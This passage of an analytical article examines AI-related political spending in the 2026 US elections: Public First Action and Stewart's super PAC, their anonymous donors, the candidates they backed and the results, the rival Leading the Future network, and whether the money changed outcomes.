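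The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, criticises both sides. Its paper *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that this money drowns out everyone else. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so the charge fits Leading the Future better than Public First. But industry donors can also affect which problems a safety group takes up. The Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area. AI companies need data centres, and Stewart's super PAC is neutral on them. That neutrality may be ordinary caution in a state where the issue divides voters, and there is no evidence that a donor asked for it.

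### The donors nobody has named

Public First lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, which makes its silence about its own donors awkward. In April, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Public First Action had moved at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors into super PACs. No other AI nonprofit was doing this then. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had given $500,000 directly to the Public First PAC, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

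Cohen is right that it is common in Washington, but the sums have grown since then. Including the money that went to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the spring, the total from anonymous donors had reached about $15 million by the end of June. Of the $80 million that Public First Action had announced by then, roughly $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic, and the super PACs' filings identify the people behind only a few million. The group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the New York primary. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more by then, so that money came from someone else.

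Knowing the missing donors' names could strengthen or weaken the conflict-of-interest charge. When Public First launched, danieleth expected its donors to include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. If people with large stakes in Anthropic gave most of the $60 million, the network depends on the company's success much more than the official gifts suggest. The charge is considerably weaker if the money came mainly from philanthropists who own no AI shares. It is also unknown whether one person gave half of the money, or whether any donor besides Anthropic attached conditions. Public First Action's tax returns will not answer these questions, because a 501(c)(4) can keep its donors' names out of the public version.

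## Which Republicans did Stewart's PAC back, and did the money help?

Stewart's super PAC, Defending Our Values PAC, spent $7.88 million on independent expenditures in the 2026 elections, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), a page that tracks its federal filings. The PAC worked mainly in the primaries. By the end of September it had raised $8.4 million, about $7.9 million of it from Public First Action. It had spent $7.77 million by then, including running costs, so it can't have bought many ads in the last weeks before the November 3 election.

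That plan makes sense in an ordinary year, because the primary decides who represents a reliably Republican district. Few people vote in primaries, so a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for much of the advertising those voters see. But 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans, and three of the PAC's candidates lost the general election in districts that Republicans had redrawn to favour their party.

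### The candidates

The sums below come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), The Texas Tribune, the Deseret News and the PAC's own filing. Most of the results come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute.

| Candidate | Seat | PAC's support | When | November result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas, 35th district | About $1.5 million | By June, with almost $480,000 before the March primary | Lost |
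| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 | Primary | Lost |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah, 3rd district | $879,000 | June primary | Probably won |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 | Primary | Won |
| Alex Mealer | Texas, 9th district | About $234,000 | By mid-March | Lost |

The PAC also spent about $302,000 on John Cowan in a Georgia primary runoff. Scott Singer, another Republican the network backed, lost in Florida's 25th district to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

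De La Cruz, the candidate the PAC spent the most on, is the brother of Representative Monica De La Cruz. His website called for tighter export controls on AI chips and better security at AI labs, which fits Public First's agenda. It also called for more AI and cryptocurrency development. He was one of only two candidates with more than $1 million in support from groups sceptical of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

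The PAC's support for Mealer is harder to reconcile with a campaign against preemption. She told the Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform national rules with safeguards, and that she would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws, while Public First Action's website lists preserving state authority over AI among its priorities. The PAC could not have known that she would endorse the framework, because the White House published it after the PAC had spent the $234,000. But it could have asked her something as basic as whether she wanted one set of national rules. If it knew her view and backed her anyway, it was treating preemption as negotiable, much as Carson does.

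The Tribune found that most of the AI super PACs' ads in Texas did not mention AI. One Leading the Future ad called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The June filing from Stewart's PAC lists its spending only as "Mailers" and "Production - TV", so it doesn't show what the ads said. If they also left out AI, many voters would not have known that the race had anything to do with it, and a victory would be little evidence that they wanted safeguards.

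### The Maloy primary

Maloy used to be chief legal counsel in Stewart's congressional office. She ran for his seat when he resigned in 2023 to spend more time with his ailing wife. In 2026 she faced Phil Lyman, a former state legislator, in the June 23 Republican primary for Utah's 3rd district.

Public First's June filing shows that the PAC had spent about $744,000 on her before May 28. Three rounds of mailers and a television production bill brought the total to $879,000 by June 3. The Deseret News reported that this made her race the eighth largest in the country for AI-related spending.

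Stewart said the PAC interviewed Maloy about AI legislation before endorsing her, as it would any other candidate. Maloy used to work for Stewart, who runs the PAC, so the interview was not much of a test. Her record still made her a reasonable choice, because she had acted as a go-between for state lawmakers and the administration after the White House killed Utah's AI transparency bill, HB 286.

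Lyman argued that the endorsement made Maloy complicit in Anthropic's effort to influence the rules for its own industry. He complained that she had spoken in favour of AI data centres in a debate without mentioning the PAC. He said a candidate does not need to coordinate with someone "to know they're buying your steak dinner". Maloy answered that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups and was focused on telling voters about her conservative record.

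Lyman was wrong if he meant that Anthropic had paid for the ads, because the company had barred Public First Action from spending its gift on federal elections. The complaint about data centres was also weak, since the PAC takes no position on them. But he was right to ask whose money it was. By June 3 the PAC had received $161,000 from individuals that year, including $105,000 from two Anthropic employees, and $4.87 million from the nonprofit. Maloy probably could not have told voters who had given most of the money.

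The two candidates disagreed about AI regulation in a debate on June 16, according to KSL's *Utah congressional debate exposes GOP fractures over Trump's national AI strategy* (2026). The timing was awkward for Maloy because the Trump administration had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, so Lyman could link her to a company in open conflict with a Republican president.

Maloy appears to have won both the primary and the November election. Gage does not list her among the network's defeated Republicans, and she helped release the outline of the SAFE AI Act later that month.

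The money probably mattered more in this race than in any of the PAC's others. Maloy had won her 2024 primary by fewer than 200 votes, and Lyman was well known in the state from his run for governor that year. But Maloy was also the incumbent and had her own record, so she didn't win only because of the ads.

### The $15 million conservative project

Public First Action's $15 million project of July 2026 aimed to win over conservatives. It began with more than $7 million in ads for three senators, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and for Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the group also planned to poll conservatives and to advertise for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology. Some of the ads would support members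 who had worked to keep preemption out of the defence bill.

Speaking for the project, Stewart complained that AI executives had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation", and said "Republicans know better". He did not mention state laws in the remarks Axios quoted, but the group he co-founded was now openly rewarding Republicans who had resisted preemption.

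The project's ads praising Hawley had a different purpose from the super PAC's campaigns, because he was not on the ballot in 2026. They could make his position on AI look popular with conservatives and encourage colleagues to join him. Republicans also held the Arkansas and Florida Senate seats and the Florida governorship, but Cotton and Moody were incumbents in Republican states and would probably have won anyway.

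Donalds is the odd choice, because Leading the Future had already pledged $5 million to his campaign. It did so to strengthen its relationship with the White House, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Two networks that disagree about AI regulation probably didn't both choose him purely for his views on AI. Public First may have wanted to make sure that a likely governor wasn't indebted only to its rival. It had some reason to hope he would listen, since governors lose power when Congress overrides state laws. But support from either network is poor evidence of how a politician will vote.

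### The defeat of Alex Bores

Public First's most expensive race was a Democratic primary. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the state's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. Either way, Carson's side of the network spent far more on Bores than Stewart's PAC spent on all its candidates. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

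Leading the Future had shown that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not obviously gain a friendlier congressman. The result was worse for Public First. Its candidate lost even though the group had outspent its rival and voters could hear a lot about AI during the primary.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats.

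### What the published totals count

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Public First's network had spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Gage, using federal filings, counts $44.4 million in independent expenditures by all the super PACs that favour stricter AI rules, including several outside Public First. Bloomberg's total therefore almost certainly includes other spending, probably issue advertising by the nonprofit.

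Other totals differ because they cover different groups:

- Gage counts $72.3 million in independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs on both sides, including $27.9 million from the industry's side.
- Stan cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker.
- Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports $48 million from AI safety groups and individual donors by mid-October.
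- Rouhandeh gives $21 million for groups sceptical of AI and more than $29 million for groups that promote it. The $21 million must leave out most of the support for Bores, who does not appear among the candidates with more than $1 million in sceptics' support.
- White's $250 million adds the cryptocurrency industry, which spent far more than the AI groups.

### Did the money change any results?

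Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry did badly. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it, including South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. But Stewart's candidates also did badly, and the simplest explanation for both results is that most of the losers were Republicans.

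Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). According to Stan, Fortune found that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leaving aside Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage names 13 general-election candidates from the two networks. Every Democrat among them won, and every Republican except Ricketts lost.

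Public First can't take much credit for Ricketts either. He was already a senator, and the group spent its $263,000 on his primary. If outside money decided the general election, it was the $13.5 million that the crypto network Fairshake spent against his independent opponent, Dan Osborn.

There is better evidence that Public First's money helped in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. But the national swing may have been enough to defeat Evans without that spending. The race also shows a difficulty with Stewart's position, since he raises money to elect Republicans while the network he co-founded helps to defeat other Republicans.

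A super PAC's win rate is a poor guide to whether its money helped, because the PAC can raise that rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. Yet only 72 percent of their dollars were spent on the winning side, which suggests that they won many cheap races and lost some very expensive ones. A fair test would compare Stewart's candidates with similar Republicans who got no help, which Bloomberg's figure of 10 out of 17 does not do.

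Data centres probably hurt Republicans as well. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state. Stewart's PAC was neutral on data centres, the one AI issue plainly moving voters, so its candidates had little to gain from voters' anger about them.

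It is unclear how many votes the issue moved. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it may have counted voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on testing frontier models.

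### The claim that spending reassures politicians

Public First could lose many of its races and still succeed if its money made other politicians less afraid of the AI industry. Several donors to the safety side gave this reason. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he stepped in because politicians might otherwise "feel like they can't say anything" for fear of a rich opponent. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told the Tribune that policymakers may be afraid of angering an industry that spends heavily on elections.

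The industry became less frightening to politicians during 2026. Curi reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. But voters probably did more to reassure politicians than Public First did. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat despite more than $64 million in crypto spending to stop him, which showed far more convincingly than any of Stewart's races that a candidate can win against industry money.

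Republicans have less reason to feel reassured, because they risk a primary challenge from Trump's allies. A new group called the Innovation Council reportedly plans to spend $100 million supporting Republicans. Its leader, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, has promised to "hold accountable" policymakers who do not stand with the president. Stewart's PAC spent less than a tenth of the $100 million. It can offer real help in a single House primary, as it did for Maloy, but could not protect many Republicans at once.
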